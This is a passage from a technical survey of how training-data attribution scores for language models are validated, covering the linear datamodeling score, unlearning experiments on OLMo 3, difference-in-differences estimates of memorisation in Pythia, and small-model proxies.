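where $\rho$ is the true rank correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, which is usually closer to zero. If the predictions and outputs are normally distributed with an ordinary correlation of 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.48 and $\tau$ is 0.33. Four subsets would then give an LDS of only 0.39 on average.

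Vary and colleagues correct this by combining the two measured correlations. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary one from 96. With four subsets, the corrected estimate was within about 3.2% of the value for all 300. That figure is for an average over 2,000 queries, and four subsets would provide almost no information about a single query. Each subset's output was also an average over 40 models, so the four subsets still required 160 models.

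Attribution scores also depend on which trained model a method uses, and averaging over several models improves them. Vary and colleagues found that two models were usually enough to predict the LDS of a larger group to within 0.008, although TRAK on CIFAR-10 required five.

### Groups that random subsets never remove

Suppose ten documents state the same fact, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. A random half of a large dataset omits all ten about once in 1,024 draws. Even with 300 such subsets, there is a 75% chance that every subset contains at least one of the ten, in which case the model would state the fact after every retraining. A method that gives the ten documents scores of zero would do better on the LDS, although deleting all ten would remove the fact.

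Smaller subsets would help, since about 35% of subsets with a tenth of the data would contain none of the ten documents. But a model trained on so little data may behave very differently from one trained on all of it. A better solution is to include or exclude the ten documents as a group, so that about half of the subsets lack them. Researchers would have to identify such groups first, and the scores would have to predict the effect of including or excluding a whole group.

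The LDS is also an average over queries, and it is usually computed on a proxy such as the loss on a reference text, so a method with a high LDS may still fail on the behaviour a developer cares about. Because the LDS is a correlation, it also does not measure the size of the predicted effects, as the example of the 99 copies showed.

### Unlearning instead of retraining

Retraining a large language model from the start of pretraining is too expensive for most researchers. Unlearning instead starts from the finished model and trains it to lose what it learned from chosen documents. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to check attribution scores for OLMo 3's pretraining data.

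One study sampled 5.68 million documents across 24 topics and 24 formats and scored them with TrackStar for four multiple-choice tests. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the study averaged them for each pairing of topic and format. For SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, literature in the format of customer support scored as most helpful. It had negative scores for ARC-Challenge, a science test, and for the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

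For each topic and test, they then had the model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest scores. As a control, it unlearned random documents from the same topic. The method follows the direction

$$\frac{g_{\text{retain}}}{\lVert g_{\text{retain}}\rVert}-\frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}}\rVert},$$

where each $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the documents to retain or forget. A descent step lowers the loss on the retained documents and raises it on the others. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost after unlearning high-scoring documents than after unlearning random ones.

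| Test | Median extra loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly identified relevant documents for SocialIQA, but not for the other tests. The intervals come from 72 comparisons (three seeds for each of 24 topics), and the seeds for a topic are not fully independent. When Matlin and colleagues averaged over seeds and compared only the 24 topics, the SocialIQA result was weaker but still significant (adjusted $p$ = 0.022). The seeds also don't show how much the result depends on which random documents the researchers drew.

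Without the random control, a drop in accuracy would have shown little beyond the general harm that unlearning does. In a separate series with 2,000 documents per topic, unlearning random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as unlearning a typical topic, or more.

The control may not have matched the selected set in size. The paper describes the random sets as equally large, but the project's results page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 1,000 random documents and 200 selected ones. Forgetting more documents would normally do more damage, so if the results page is right, the SocialIQA result is more impressive, and the larger control may explain the reversed result for ARC-Challenge.

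The damage was not always specific to the intended ability either. Matlin and colleagues divided the loss on the target test by the average change on the other three. For literature, the topic they chose for SocialIQA, this ratio was 8.6 with high-scoring documents and 11.6 with random ones. They conclude that attribution scores imperfectly predict how much unlearning will harm an ability. A revised version reports that the selective effect also appeared in two other open models, though different parts of their data supported social reasoning.

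### Why unlearning is not deletion

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) introduces this unlearning experiment as a test of whether the model would get worse if the researchers deleted the data. Unlearning tests this only if it produces roughly the model that training without the documents would have produced.

Unlearning is a favourable test for gradient methods, much like the single extra training step in the fact-tracing experiments. The first small step of unlearning a document reverses a training step on it, and gradient alignment estimates the effect of that step. If training on a document would strengthen a behaviour, unlearning it will at first weaken the behaviour, even if the model originally learned the behaviour from other documents. The scores can still fail, because TrackStar modifies the gradients and unlearning takes many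 steps. They had little or no success on three of the four tests.

Unlearning can also remove more than the effect of training on the chosen documents. Matlin and colleagues normally stopped when the model predicted those documents as poorly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of them. A model that had never seen the documents would predict them considerably better than that, because it could still predict their grammar and much of their content.

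Unlearning may leave knowledge behind. *OriginBlame* (2026), which describes a system for tracking the origin of training data, reports that content could still be extracted after unlearning the records that contained it, and attributes this to knowledge absorbed "beyond record boundaries". That evaluation used one model, one seed and three authors. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtering data before training was ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method when an adversary fine-tuned the model afterwards.

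Researchers can test unlearning as a substitute for retraining at a scale where retraining is feasible. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) compared influence estimates from unlearning with the results of training without an entire dataset. Close agreement would support using unlearning for similar datasets and behaviours. Without such a check, unlearning supports claims only about what can be removed from the finished model. Matlin and colleagues limit their claim to regions of the corpus and say that their experiment does not identify individual documents as causes.

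### Random data order as a natural experiment

Researchers can estimate some causal effects from a single training run. If developers shuffle the data and go through it once, each text appears at a random point in training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this randomness to measure how much training on a text improves the model's ability to predict that text.

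They compared text from one part of the training run with text that the model never trained on. Let $Y_c(g)$ be the average log-probability that checkpoint $c$ gives to text from training step $g$, and let $Y_c(\infty)$ be the same for the untrained text. The estimated effect is

$$\big[Y_c(g)-Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[Y_c(\infty)-Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

If the log-probability of the trained text rises by 30 and that of the untrained text by 20, the estimated effect is 10. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the improvement that would have occurred anyway.

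The method assumes that, had the model not trained on a text, it would have improved on that text as much as it did on the untrained text. It also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Random training order makes the first assumption plausible, but if the untrained text contains near copies of the trained text, the model improves on those too, and the estimate is too small. Lesci and colleagues reduced this risk by using models trained on a deduplicated corpus.

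They applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 sequences the models had not been trained on. Checkpoints were available only every 1,000 steps, so they treated all the text between two checkpoints as one group. Training on a text usually improved its prediction immediately, but by the end of the first pass through the data the effect was often no longer detectable. Larger models retained more, and retention was strongest for text from the end of the pass.

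The natural experiment has the advantage of measuring effects in the specific model that someone trained, while retraining usually gives an average over many possible models. But the natural experiment gives average effects for groups of texts, not for single texts, and the outcome it measures is memorisation of the text itself.

Extending this method to flattery would be difficult, because every part of the data may affect the same overall rate of flattery, leaving no untouched comparison group. Facts are more promising, since one could compare facts whose only source came before a checkpoint with facts whose only source came after it. Such a study should first confirm that it can detect the effect immediately after the model trains on a fact, when the effect ought to be largest. Otherwise, a null result at the end of training would mean very little. Lesci and colleagues suggest using the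 immediate effect to choose the sample size.

### Further training and smaller models

Training the finished model further on an example takes much less compute than retraining from scratch, and the control is to train for the same number of steps on random data. This method assumes that training on the example now has the same effect as it did the first time. That may not hold, since Lesci and colleagues found that the immediate effect of a text on their models depended on when it appeared in training and followed the learning rate. The finished model may also have already learned what the example teaches, so this method is best suited to claims about how further training on an example would change the model.

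Using a small model as a stand-in for a larger one assumes that the same data affect both models similarly. This holds fairly well for memorisation. The pattern of effects over training in Pythia's 410-million-parameter model closely predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model. The 70- and 160-million-parameter models were less informative, possibly because their training was unstable. The assumption may hold less well for other behaviours, since influence rankings in the emergent-misalignment experiments often differed between models.

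A small model that never shows the behaviour can't be used to test its cause. Where the behaviour does appear, researchers can repeat the removal and its random control at several sizes and check whether the difference between them persists as the models grow. They can also use the small models to measure how much results vary between seeds. If that variation is no larger at full size, they can use it to estimate how large an effect must be for one or two expensive runs to detect it.
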